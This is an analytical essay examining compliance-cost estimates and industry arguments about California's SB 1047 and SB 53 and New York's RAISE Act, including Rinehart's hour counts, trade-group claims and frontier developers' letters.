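Rinehart warned in a March article that AI regulation could cost billions of dollars across the economy. That is true of the California privacy rules, but mostly because they apply to so many businesses, each of which faces a modest cost.

For risk assessments, the economists multiplied 120 hours by an average wage of $56.40 an hour to get $6,768 per business. The privacy law covers 52,326 businesses. The first-year total would be $354 million if all of them had to carry out an assessment, $177 million if half did, and $89 million if a quarter did. The economists averaged these three figures to get $207 million. They then added $835 million for automated decisions, $2.0 billion for cybersecurity audits and $369 million for other updates to the rules, which brought the first-year total to about $3.4 billion.

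For the frontier AI laws, the same kind of calculation covers only a handful of companies. If six large developers each spent $6,768, the total would be about $41,000. If each needed 2,810 hours at a lawyer's wage, the total would be about $1.7 million. A frontier developer could need more than 20 times as many hours as a business doing a privacy assessment, and the law would still cost industry far less overall than the privacy assessments.

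Rinehart's own ten-year totals for the privacy rules are less reliable. He estimated $4 billion to $7 billion for risk assessments, using the official figures and a 2% discount rate, which reduces the value of later costs. But $207 million in the first year plus nine years at the official $31 million to $62 million comes to less than $800 million, even before discounting. Ten years at the full first-year cost would total only about $2.1 billion. Either the calculation has an error or it includes costs that he doesn't describe in the article.

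Rinehart's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025) has a similar gap. It applies the method to AB 1018, a bill on automated decision systems across the whole economy. Claude estimated a developer's costs at no more than $132,000 in the first year, with yearly costs nearly doubling once audits began in 2030. Yet the article's highest ten-year total for a developer is $8.3 million, an average of more than $800,000 a year. Rinehart's RAISE Act estimate is given only in hours, so it doesn't have this problem, but any long-run cost calculated from those hours with his ten-year method would.

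### From hours to dollars

Rinehart did not convert the RAISE Act hours into money, but this is easy to do with the wage rates in his other articles. The privacy study's rate of $56.40 an hour is the simple average of the wages for office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61), so using it assumes that each group does a third of the work. At that rate, the lowest first-year estimate of 1,070 hours would cost about $60,000. The highest estimate of 2,810 hours would cost about $283,000 if lawyers did all the work.

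These are small amounts for a large frontier developer. For a company at the $500 million threshold, $283,000 is 0.06% of annual revenue. It is also about 0.3% of the $100 million in computing costs that brought a newly trained model under the June RAISE Act. Most companies with the fullest duties have revenue well above $500 million, so they would spend a smaller share of it.

However, the wages are probably too low. They are averages across many kinds of business, leave out benefits and office costs, and don't cover engineers, who would do much of the work on a safety protocol. In the September article, Rinehart left the hourly rates to the models. Grok's were $65 and $70, Claude's about $85 to $110, and Gemini's $150 to $250 for a mix of senior technical and legal staff. Grok's rates didn't match its own breakdown, which works out at $79.50. Rinehart also marked other calculation errors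 in the published chats.

Outside specialists cost even more. Rinehart used a rate of $148 an hour for cybersecurity consultants from Contractrates.fyi, a site that collects contractors' reported rates, and gave a market rate of $395 an hour for engineers who build websites and apps. He gave no rate for outside lawyers, so the last row of the table assumes $1,000 an hour, a high rate meant to represent a large law firm.

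| Hourly rate | First year (1,070–2,810 hours) | Each later year (280–1,600 hours) | Highest first-year cost as a share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $56.40, privacy study average | $60,000–$158,000 | $16,000–$90,000 | 0.03% |
| $100.61, lawyer's wage | $108,000–$283,000 | $28,000–$161,000 | 0.06% |
| $148, cybersecurity consultant | $158,000–$416,000 | $41,000–$237,000 | 0.08% |
| $395, contract engineer | $423,000–$1.1 million | $111,000–$632,000 | 0.22% |
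| $1,000, assumed outside law firm | $1.1 million–$2.8 million | $280,000–$1.6 million | 0.56% |

The hourly rate affects the estimated cost more than the number of hours does. The highest first-year estimate of hours is 2.6 times the lowest, while the assumed law firm rate is almost 18 times the average wage. Still, for 2,810 hours of work to cost 1% of $500 million, each hour would have to cost about $1,780. A company probably wouldn't pay an outside firm for all of that work, since its own staff would have to describe its tests and security.

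In addition to labour costs, developers would pay New York a charge for running its law. In the earlier illustration with five large developers, each would pay about $124,000 to $560,000 a year. At ordinary wages, this charge could exceed the cost of all the hours in Rinehart's highest estimate.

Published dollar estimates for California's frontier bills seem to be rarer still. Rinehart's articles don't include one for SB 1047 or SB 53. One of the few available figures comes from Dean Ball, who assumed that filing SB 1047's yearly certificate would cost tens of thousands of dollars or more. If it cost $50,000, that would pay for about 500 hours of work at a lawyer's wage. That much work is plausible because, when Ball wrote, the bill required the certificate to be signed under penalty of perjury.

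### What the hours leave out

All these figures mainly count time spent on writing, reviewing, training and reporting. The early RAISE Act also required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place and to protect their models against theft and misuse. Claude's breakdown includes hours for describing tests and recording their results, but none for running the tests, building safeguards or improving security.

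Testing and security work could easily cost more than the paperwork. Tests for dangerous capabilities need computing power and specialists in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. If a developer spent 1% of a $100 million training budget on these tests, they would cost $1 million, more than three times the $283,000 estimate. The 1% is only an illustration, since neither Rinehart nor the Claude output gives a price for testing or security. The share of the cost attributable to the law would depend on which tests the company would have run anyway.

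The audit estimate is also incomplete, because it leaves out the auditor's fee. Claude's 300 to 400 hours cover choosing an auditor, preparing material and editing the report for publication. At a lawyer's wage, this staff time would cost about $30,000 to $40,000. As a distant comparison, California's privacy study estimated $2.0 billion for cybersecurity audits, or about $38,000 for each of the 52,326 businesses, and more if only some of them need an audit. An audit of a frontier developer would probably cost more than that, because few firms can do the work and the auditor would have to understand how the company tests its models for catastrophic risks.

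Neither final law requires this expense, although New York may still add it. Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's senate sponsor, introduced a separate bill on outside verification of AI developers' compliance on 15 May 2026, according to the bill tracker Smith Moses (2026). The last action the tracker lists is the bill's referral to the senate's technology committee.

The estimates of hours don't include the cost of delay. If a late transparency report held back a product, a company with $500 million in annual revenue could lose a tenth of that, or $50 million a year, for as long as the delay lasted. After about two days, the lost sales would equal the highest first-year estimate of hours, priced at a lawyer's wage.

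## Industry predictions of wider economic damage

Many opponents of the bills worried less about paperwork than about losing jobs and tax revenue if companies closed or left. The most detailed case for this concern is Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills*, a six-page study of SB 1047 dated 12 August 2024 and published by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber). Encina concludes that "substantial portions" of the state's AI-related industries would close or leave the state. The study doesn't give a compliance cost per firm, the probability that a firm would leave or the number of firms likely to leave. Encina acknowledges that the losses are hard to quantify because the industry is so young.

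### From the cost threshold to the tax base

Encina starts with the $100 million threshold, which was meant to exempt smaller companies. Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had asked in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024) whether the threshold covered data sets, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs, human feedback, or the cost of a base model that someone else had trained. Encina quotes these questions and concludes that start-ups have little assurance of being exempt.

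The bill's text already settled most of these questions. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in June 2024 counts only computing power, not salaries, data or human feedback, and values it at the average market price of cloud computing when training starts. The version in print before the committee's changes also priced only computing power, so the answer was available when Midha's interview appeared on 19 June. It is less clear whether earlier training runs count, because the text doesn't mention failed or experimental runs. A company might have needed legal advice about this if its training costs were close to $100 million, but not if they were far below.

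Encina's next argument is about liability. It cites 2023 research showing that several chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, could be made to produce objectionable content despite their safeguards. If safeguards can fail like this, a developer might be unable to affirm that its model posed no unreasonable risk. This is a real technical problem, but the bill was concerned with mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million and harms of similar gravity. Encina doesn't discuss how likely a developer would be to face a lawsuit over such harms.

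To show what California could lose, the study cites figures for the state's share of the AI industry, some of which are hard to reconcile. In one source, Bay Area companies account for 59% of AI job postings in the United States, while in another, all of California accounts for only 15.31%. The first may count jobs by the employer's headquarters, or the two may define AI jobs differently. Encina includes both figures without comment, and CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) repeats only the 59%.

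The employment figures cover a much broader industry than AI. Encina counts 111,259 workers in California, with total wages of $24.0 billion, in a federal statistical category that covers most research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences other than nanotechnology and biotechnology. Encina chose the category because it includes companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but does not estimate how many of the workers have jobs related to AI. CalChamber introduces the same figures in its article with the statement that "California's AI jobs are high-paying ones".

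Encina estimates that these workers paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax in 2023. That is about $16,700 each, so Encina seems to have taken the tax a single person would owe on the average wage of $215,968 and multiplied it by the number of workers. Treating everyone as single overstates the tax that married workers pay. Using one average wage probably understates the total, because California taxes higher incomes at higher rates. These errors are much smaller than the error from counting researchers who don't work on AI.

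The study also states that capital gains tax revenue rose from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years, "a 32% increase". The increase is 132%, or about 9% a year. The mistake, which CalChamber repeated, weakens Encina's own argument by understating the growth. Encina says that AI companies produced only part of this revenue but doesn't estimate how much.

Predicting a loss from a tax base requires knowing what share of the base comes from AI companies and what share of those companies would leave. If a tenth of the 111,259 workers were in AI and a tenth of those left, the state would lose about $19 million a year in income tax at Encina's rate. If half were in AI and half of those left, it would lose about $465 million a year. Encina gives no reason to prefer either of these figures, or a figure of zero.

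Even the lower figure is more than six times the $2.8 million that California's 2026-27 budget proposals included for enforcing SB 53. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) is therefore right that even slight migration could matter to a state that relies heavily on capital gains taxes, but it is an open question whether the bill would cause that migration. The Legislative Analyst's Office also thought that regulation might affect tax revenue, but considered the effect too uncertain to estimate.

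### The other opponents' claims

The other main opponents did not publish a cost per developer either. The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) and nine other groups signed a letter on SB 1047 in May 2024. Around the same time, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, campaigned against an early version of the bill (*SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*). Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Senator Wiener a 14-page letter in August, and CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) followed late that month. CalChamber and two other trade groups wrote about SB 53 in 2025. In New York, the American Innovators Network's campaign page, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, and the AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, urged Governor Hochul not to sign the RAISE Act as passed.

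| Source | Version of the bill | Evidence of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from SIIA and others | SB 1047 as amended on 30 April 2024 | Asserts "high compliance costs" for developers; puts state costs in the tens of millions of dollars, without a breakdown |
| Chamber of Progress | SB 1047 before the June 2024 amendments | Mechanism: start-ups pay for compliance before they know whether a product will succeed; no figure |
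| Andreessen Horowitz | SB 1047 before the August 2024 amendments | Mechanisms: legal fees, liability and relocation; figures on start-up funding and model size, but not on cost |
| NVCA | SB 1047 in August 2024 | Mechanism: departing start-ups reduce tax revenue; no figure |
| CalChamber | SB 1047 after the first August 2024 amendments | Mechanism: liability for other people's misuse; asserts a "potentially devastating" effect; no figure |
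| Letter from three trade groups | SB 53 as amended on 5 September 2025 | Asserts "significant costs"; no figure |
| American Innovators Network | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | "Hundreds of thousands" of jobs at risk, without a source; mechanism: start-ups grow into coverage |
| AI Alliance | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Mechanisms: fewer open models and research moving away; figures only on the size of New York City's AI sector |

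The American Innovators Network's jobs figure, "hundreds of thousands", is the least plausible number in the table. It is at least about five times the estimate from the AI Alliance, which was on the same side and put the number of AI or AI-adjacent jobs in New York City at just over 40,000. The network may have counted jobs at businesses that only use AI, but it doesn't explain the figure on its campaign page.

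The letter on SB 53, reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warns that the bill "imposes significant costs on innovating performant but responsible" models. The same three groups had also signed a May 2024 letter that used those words about SB 1047. That bill required a shutdown capability and an assessment of each model's dangers before training. SB 53 required neither, so the repeated sentence can't be an estimate of what SB 53 in particular would cost.

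CalChamber's *2025 Business Issues Privacy and Cybersecurity Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers an explanation for the lack of figures, describing SB 1047 as a "moving target" whose constant changes made its full impact hard to analyze. The bill did change, but the changes also weakened several of the mechanisms in the table.

### Unclear duties and liability

The complaint about unclear duties was well founded in the first half of 2024. Under the spring version of SB 1047, a developer could avoid most duties if it determined before training that a model would not have hazardous capabilities. CalChamber called this a catch-22, because a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The Assembly committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it in June. Chamber of Progress had predicted that the perjury clause would drive developers out of California, but the legislature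 dropped the clause in August.

The remaining uncertainty was about the word "reasonable". The July text required a protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill's only definition of this phrase was that it did not mean certainty, and that the industry had no standard tests for an auditor to apply. After the August amendments, CalChamber was still asking whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer couldn't rule out misuse by others. House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who also opposed the bill, acknowledged that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity but still saw substantial problems.

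CalChamber's reading is too strict, because courts apply reasonableness standards to many dangerous products without requiring the maker to eliminate all risk. A developer would still have had to pay for legal advice on what the standard required. Andreessen Horowitz argued that this favours big companies, which have their own lawyers, while start-ups depend on expensive outside firms. At the $1,000 an hour assumed earlier for a large law firm, 500 hours of advice would cost $500,000. That is a lot for a small company, but only 0.5% of the $100 million computing cost above which the bill covered a newly trained model.

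Wiener (2024) argued that SB 1047 added little to the liability developers already had. In an open letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (a start-up investor and Andreessen Horowitz, respectively), he noted that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever the model's size. Under the bill, he wrote, only the Attorney General could sue, and only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed.

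Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability is limited because contracts with users usually bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. This doesn't fit the harms in the bill very well, because someone injured by a biological weapon, or a city whose water system was attacked, would probably have no contract with the developer. The firm made a better point about remedies, that a court could order a developer to shut down or delete a model, and start-ups with products built on it would suddenly lose access.

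Much of this objection no longer applied once the final laws left out the ban on unsafe release. In their 2025 letter, the trade groups make narrower complaints. They argue that 15 days may be too short to investigate an incident before reporting it, and they ask for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state can impose a penalty.

### Models that other people change

Open-source developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and change them. They cannot monitor every copy or prevent users from removing the model's safeguards. Several opponents predicted that making developers liable for what others did with their models would end open-source releases.

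The Assembly committee agreed with part of this argument. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took over responsibility for it only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation needed to train a model at the bill's threshold. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after others had changed it that much. It cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text), and OpenAI's own guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one for every 65 million in the original training.

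The committee's solution was to let a state regulator adjust the threshold from 2027. The August amendments added a dollar limit. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the original developer was still responsible for a version that someone else had fine-tuned for less than $10 million. Removing a model's safeguards can cost far less than that, so the limit didn't fix the mismatch. The standard of care protected the developer by requiring reasonable precautions rather than a guarantee. Nobody could have known how a court would apply that standard to a model that anyone can alter, so some companies might well have decided not to publish their largest models.

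The objection to the shutdown requirement, which critics called a "kill switch", was weaker. Andreessen Horowitz read the bill as requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy of a covered model, even copies they didn't control. But the June text counted an unmodified copy as a "derivative", and the requirement extended to derivatives only if the developer controlled them. The committee explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into its own hardware rather than into the model.

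In New York, the AI Alliance similarly argued that an open-source developer would have to assess the risks of every smaller model that others trained to imitate its own, a practice called distillation. It also called the 72-hour incident deadline infeasible, because an incident could include unauthorised use of weights that were already public. The amended act defines an incident more narrowly, which addresses most of this complaint, because an event that causes actual harm is easier to discover than a change somebody makes to a downloaded file.

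### Start-ups and the size thresholds

Supporters of SB 1047 thought its thresholds would keep it from burdening small companies. *SB 1047 is weakened*, a LessWrong post, dismissed the idea that a company spending over $100 million on computing could be a struggling "little guy".

Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because many AI start-ups had raised well over that amount to train their models. But the threshold is for computing cost, not money raised, so a start-up that had raised $150 million would reach it only by spending two-thirds of that on computing power for one model.

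The firm also wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's limit of 3 × 10^25 operations, and that coverage would at least triple within a year. That limit applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The three models were trained from scratch, for which the limit was 10^26 operations. According to the Assembly committee, the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that amount.

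The prediction that start-ups would grow into coverage is more persuasive for SB 1047's computing threshold than for its cost threshold. At the growth rate Andreessen Horowitz cited, 4.1 times a year, a developer training at 3 × 10^25 operations would pass the 10^26 threshold in about ten months. But a model was covered only if the computing also cost over $100 million, and only the legislature could change that amount, except for inflation adjustments. As computing became cheaper, a training run of 10^26 operations would eventually cost less than that and no longer be covered.

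The prediction fits SB 53 and the final RAISE Act better, because they have no cost test and cheaper computing will bring more start-ups above 10^26 operations. These start-ups will have only the lighter duties, though, until their revenue passes the threshold for large developers. a16z's *What counts as an AI startup* raises the harder question of whether a developer that builds on someone else's open-source model passes 10^26, since the count could include its own operations, the original trainer's, or both.

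The trade groups' letter on SB 53 took the opposite position on small companies, objecting that the revenue threshold leaves out some that can build dangerous models, such as China's DeepSeek. It also quoted a warning from Governor Newsom's expert group that such a threshold could catch big companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A test based on a model's risk might well be better for safety, but it would impose the fullest duties, and their costs, on some start-ups that SB 53 exempts from them.

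The American Innovators Network wrongly predicted that the RAISE Act would eventually cover every New York start-up. It claimed that the act's $100 million threshold included all the research a company had done over its lifetime. The June text counted spending over time, but only on computing for frontier models, and it applied only to developers that had trained at least one such model. The network also warned that the law covered distilled models costing just $5 million. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling one model would still have been exempt, because its total spending was below $100 million.

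CalChamber's floor alert argues that even start-ups below the thresholds could be harmed. Most small AI companies build products on bigger developers' models, and they would lose access to the best ones if liability made those developers withhold them. No one seems to have estimated this effect, which would depend on how many developers stopped publishing their models.

### Whether moving away would help

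Midha predicted that most start-ups would "simply have to relocate" to other states or countries. Wiener replied that SB 1047, like the state's privacy law, would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. A start-up that moved would therefore still bear the cost of complying unless it gave up its Californian customers.

Andreessen Horowitz disagreed. Its letter on SB 1047 argued that developers could avoid the bill by moving, because the text didn't mention any connection to California and courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its territory. The same letter also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it placed a tremendous burden on interstate commerce. A lawyer can make both arguments in case one fails, but a law that companies could escape by leaving California would not burden the rest of the country much.

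Moving out of California might have let a company avoid some duties, but probably not most of them. A company that trained a model in Texas and sold access to Californians would still be releasing it in California, so the rules on release would very likely have applied. It is less certain whether California could also have required a safety protocol and a shutdown capability before training in Texas, and because the bill was vetoed, no court had to decide.

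The RAISE Act was clearer on this. According to the AI Alliance's own summary, the June text covered frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so a company that moved its laboratory to New Jersey and kept its New York customers would still be covered. The AI Alliance had a stronger case about laboratories that did research in the state but released nothing there. The act exempted universities' academic research but not corporate research, so these laboratories could have avoided the law by moving or ending their work with New York universities.

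Companies can also keep a product out of a market. Andreessen Horowitz noted that Apple and Meta said in 2024 that they would withhold some AI models and features from the European Union because of its rules. But if a company with $500 million in annual revenue made a tenth of its sales in California, it would lose $50 million in annual sales by leaving. Rinehart's highest estimate for the RAISE Act's paperwork, even at law-firm rates, is less than $3 million. Fear of a large damages award under SB 1047 could have made leaving more attractive.

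The evidence that companies were already leaving California is about technology in general. Andreessen Horowitz reported that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs since 2022, and that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023. Bay Area start-ups received 52.6% of the world's AI start-up funding that year, according to Encina. Wiener said that people had predicted an exodus after every major regulation and had always been wrong, though he gave no figures either.

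The trade groups also warned that cloud computing customers would leave. SB 1047 required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether they intended to do so, and keep records for seven years. CalChamber expected this to push customers towards foreign providers. The smallest cluster the rule covered would have taken about 12 days at full theoretical speed to perform 10^26 operations, so few customers would have rented that much computing power. SB 53 has no such rule.

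### Different rules in different states

In their May 2024 letter, the trade groups argued that AI safety was a federal matter. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was already working on testing guidelines, and the groups feared that developers would have to follow separate federal and California rules. The American Innovators Network made the same argument about New York a year later.

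The final laws reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. SB 53 overrides local rules on frontier models, so developers won't face separate requirements from California cities and counties. New York's amendment brought its law close to California's. Where the two still differ, a company can usually satisfy both by following the stricter one.

The cost could still grow if more states pass their own laws, even if they copy the same text. If ten more states each set up an office and charged large developers for it, as New York will, each company would pay an extra $1.2 million to $5.6 million a year in state charges alone, based on the earlier illustrative figures of $124,000 to $560,000 per developer.

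## What the developers said about their own burden

Frontier developers know how long their safety work takes, so they could have checked the outside estimates better than anyone, but none of the statements below includes a figure in hours or dollars. Anthropic called the burden feasible, while OpenAI, Google and Meta argued mostly about liability, the effect on California, and whether a state should regulate frontier AI.

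In the table, "none found" means the company's letter, or press coverage of it, contains no such statement. "Not researched" means the company may have taken a position that the table leaves out.

| Developer | Position on SB 1047 | On the cost of SB 1047 | On already doing the work | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2024: support if amended; August: benefits "likely outweigh" costs | "Feasible" for companies like itself; no figure | It and most frontier developers had similar policies | Support; duties "would formalize practices" | Not researched |
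| OpenAI | Oppose | None found | Federal commitments "reinforced our existing practices" | Not researched | Not researched |
| Google | Oppose unless amended | None found | None found | Not researched | Not researched |
| Meta | "Concerns" | "Unrealistic obligations" on open-source developers; no figure | None found | Not researched | Not researched |
| Microsoft | Wrote to lawmakers; press coverage counts it as an opponent | None found | None found | Not researched | Not researched |
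| xAI | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |

### Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047

Anthropic (2024) sent its first letter on SB 1047 to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, on 23 July. It did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to if the legislature made all the changes the company proposed. Anthropic had already applied its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to two major product launches, and called it "a reasonable burden" for any company that could afford to spend over $100 million training a model.

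That phrase describes the cost of Anthropic's own policy, not the cost of the bill. Anthropic itself chose what to test and could rewrite the policy at any time. Under the July text, the state could have sued a developer for large penalties over an inadequate plan, even if nobody had been harmed.

The letter also contains rare evidence of how much work is involved. Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, spent months drafting and refining the policy, then found many ambiguities when they first applied it. If three people had each worked on it half-time for four months, they would have spent about 1,040 hours. The Claude estimate for the RAISE Act allowed only 400 to 600 hours for writing a safety protocol, which may be too low for a company starting from nothing. Anthropic had already done this work, so its incremental cost would have been much smaller.

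Some of Anthropic's objections were about compliance work. It thought a developer could not describe all its tests in reproducible detail before starting a training run that might last months. It expected that a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would distract the people dealing with them. It also objected to whistleblower rules that covered contractors, from "data labelers to food vendors", because a large developer might have thousands or even hundreds of thousands of them.

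But Anthropic's main complaint was about enforcement before any harm had occurred. It wanted companies to write their own safety plans and to share liability if a catastrophe happened partly because a plan fell short of best practice. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the amended SB 1047 and with SB 53.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as signed |
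|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only the duties to publish a safety plan, follow it and be honest about it, except where a catastrophe is imminent | Partly: penalties required harm or imminent danger, but the state could seek court orders earlier | Largely: a large developer writes its own framework and must follow it |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but some powers moved to another agency | No such division |
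| Remove the references to perjury | Yes | No such references |
| Remove the rules on uniform pricing | Yes | No such rules |
| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | No | No such checks |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | No, still 72 hours | Yes, unless there is imminent danger |
| Exclude contractors from the whistleblower rules | Partly: narrower rules | Yes |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Partly: above $10 million | No dollar threshold |

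The fine-tuning request could have increased some developers' exposure. The original developer of a model that cost $500 million would have remained responsible for versions that others had spent up to $50 million altering. Meta, which released its Llama models for anyone to download and modify, would have been more exposed than a company that kept its models' weights private.

Anthropic (2024) wrote again on 21 August, to Governor Newsom, and placed the amended bill "halfway between" the original and its own proposal. It now believed the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though it was not certain, and that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours", given the importance of preventing catastrophic misuse. Its judgment of feasibility therefore depended partly on how serious it considered the risk, and a developer that thought catastrophe very unlikely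 might have found the same work unreasonable.

In its second letter, Anthropic raised a concern about audits that it had not mentioned in the first. Under the amended bill, a state agency could set binding requirements for auditors, who would check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty to take "reasonable care". Judging whether a company's tests were good enough would probably take an auditor more time and expertise than only checking whether the company had followed its own plan. Anthropic did not expect the audit provisions to cause unnecessary enforcement, but found their wording ambiguous. It considered the remaining burdens manageable if state agencies applied the law carefully.

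Anthropic's approval is not entirely independent evidence about the amended bill, because the company helped shape it. According to thezvi, many of the August changes followed Anthropic's suggestions. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* quotes Wiener telling a reporter that he had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry".

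### The opponents of SB 1047

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill. In it, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon mentioned the supervisory board but not the Frontier Model Division, which the amendments had removed, so he was probably responding to the same amended text that Anthropic found feasible. He did not discuss how much work compliance would take.

Kwon objected mainly to the state's role. He argued that the federal government should handle the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons because its agencies had the expertise, and that states competing for the same few specialists would spread them too thinly. He also predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California, and quoted a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren that companies might "simply not release models in California".

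Anthropic agreed that the federal government might be the best body to handle national security risks, but its August letter, unlike OpenAI's, expressed doubt that Congress would act in time. The two companies therefore disagreed more about Congress than about the work a developer would have to do.

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" and that it acknowledged the bill was implementable, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His first claim was mostly right. Kwon objected to giving state bodies responsibility for the safety protocols, but he didn't identify any testing or reporting duty that OpenAI could not meet. The second claim was an overstatement, because Kwon wrote only that OpenAI supported the intent behind some of the bill's provisions, not that the bill was implementable.

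OpenAI's Kwon wrote that voluntary federal commitments had "reinforced our existing practices", but he didn't compare those practices with the duties in SB 1047. He described the commitments as part of President Biden's executive order on AI, although he had correctly separated the two earlier in the letter. His remark is evidence that OpenAI did some safety work, but not of how much more the bill would have required.

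In June 2024 Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, sent Wiener a five-page letter criticising a "mandate to meet standards that don't exist", as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He wrote that there were no benchmarks for the safety tests the bill required. A developer that doesn't know which tests are sufficient to comply may run too many or too few.

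Anthropic had described the same problem but proposed letting each company design its own plan and learn from experience. SB 53 takes that approach, so Meta's point about missing benchmarks is a weaker objection to it.

Sherman's other main objection was that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they weren't equipped to prevent, which he argued would discourage them from releasing open-source models, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), a repost of a POLITICO newsletter. The European Audiovisual Observatory also quotes his complaint about "regulatory fragmentation", meaning different rules in different places. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that in August Meta's California policy lead, Kevin McKinley, called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix", apparently because Meta doubted that edits to individual clauses would be enough.

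Less is known about Google's argument. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* cites a legislative analysis that lists Google as opposed unless amended and Meta as having concerns. *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*, a CalMatters article published by LAist, quotes Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint attributes a very similar warning to Meta. Perhaps both companies made it, or one of the reports confused them. Either way, the warning is about where companies would choose to work and includes no cost estimate. The LAist article also mentions a lengthy letter from Microsoft but doesn't report what Microsoft said about its own costs.

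No frontier developer testified on its own behalf at an Assembly committee hearing on 18 June. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), the strongest language about cost came from a witness for a small weather-forecasting company in San Diego. He warned of "impossible compliance burdens" but acknowledged that the bill would not cover his company's current model. The other main opposition witness came from CalChamber.

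At the same hearing, Wiener told the committee that the large developers "all say that they are doing or intend to do" the safety evaluations in the bill. Ari Kagan, speaking for one of the bill's sponsors, added that Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised similar action at a summit in Seoul a month earlier. These statements cover both work that companies had done and work they had only promised. A company that had promised a safety framework but hadn't started writing it would still have had to pay for the whole document, though the law would have added that cost only if the company would otherwise have broken its promise.

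### Anthropic's support for SB 53

Anthropic supported SB 53, and the legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), quotes its letter. Anthropic wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches, and contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

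Anthropic could describe its own practices from direct knowledge, but it was also speaking for three rivals. OpenAI's remark about its "existing practices" offers some support, although it dates from 2024 and refers to federal commitments. A "similar" approach may also leave out items the law requires. For example, a developer could publish a framework on biological weapons and cyberattacks and still have to add a section on the risks of using its models internally.

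Even for Anthropic, the letter describes existing practices that match only part of the law. It mentions the Responsible Scaling Policy and system cards, which correspond to SB 53's frontier AI framework and transparency report. The letter has no example for the incident reports to the state or the regular summaries of risks from internal use. SB 53 also requires a large developer to let employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, and to send anyone who does so a monthly update on the investigation. Anthropic may already have had such a system, but the letter doesn't mention one.

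The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's revised analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists Anthropic as a supporter and no other frontier developer on either side. This is weak evidence of what the others thought, because the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments appeared the week before.

Trade-group positions are not a reliable substitute for developers' own statements, because a company can disagree with its trade group, as Anthropic did in its August letter on SB 1047. According to Transformer, all the major AI companies, including Anthropic, either lobbied against the bill themselves or belonged to groups that did.

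### Bores's claim about the RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores similarly wrote that New York's RAISE Act "will not require many changes" at the vast majority of AI companies, and would simply remove any economic incentive to cut corners or abandon a safety plan. Rinehart quoted this in June 2025 and responded with his estimate of the hours a developer would need to comply.

Both men could be right, because Rinehart counted the full cost and Bores described only the changes. Bores's sentence is also easier to defend as written than as a claim about frontier developers, because the vast majority of AI companies don't train models large enough for the act to cover and would have had nothing to change. The act's cost depends on the few companies that do train such models.

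Bores's claim became more plausible once the legislature dropped the yearly audit from the bill. The audit would have been a substantial new task for a developer that had never hired an auditor, even one that already had a good safety plan.

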